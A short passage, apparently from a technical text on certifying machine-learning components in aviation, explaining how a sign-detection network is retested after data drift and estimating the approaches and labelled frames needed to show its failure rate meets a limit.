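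Because the sign detector does not steer the aircraft, developers can still test the new network by replaying the old test recordings, provided they did not use them for training. Those recordings do not cover the condition that caused the drift, so developers need about 15,000 new approaches without a missing alert to show that q meets its limit in that condition. A single aircraft would take ten years to make that many approaches, but a fleet of 500 would take about a week if the condition affects all of them. People then have to label up to 180,000 frames.
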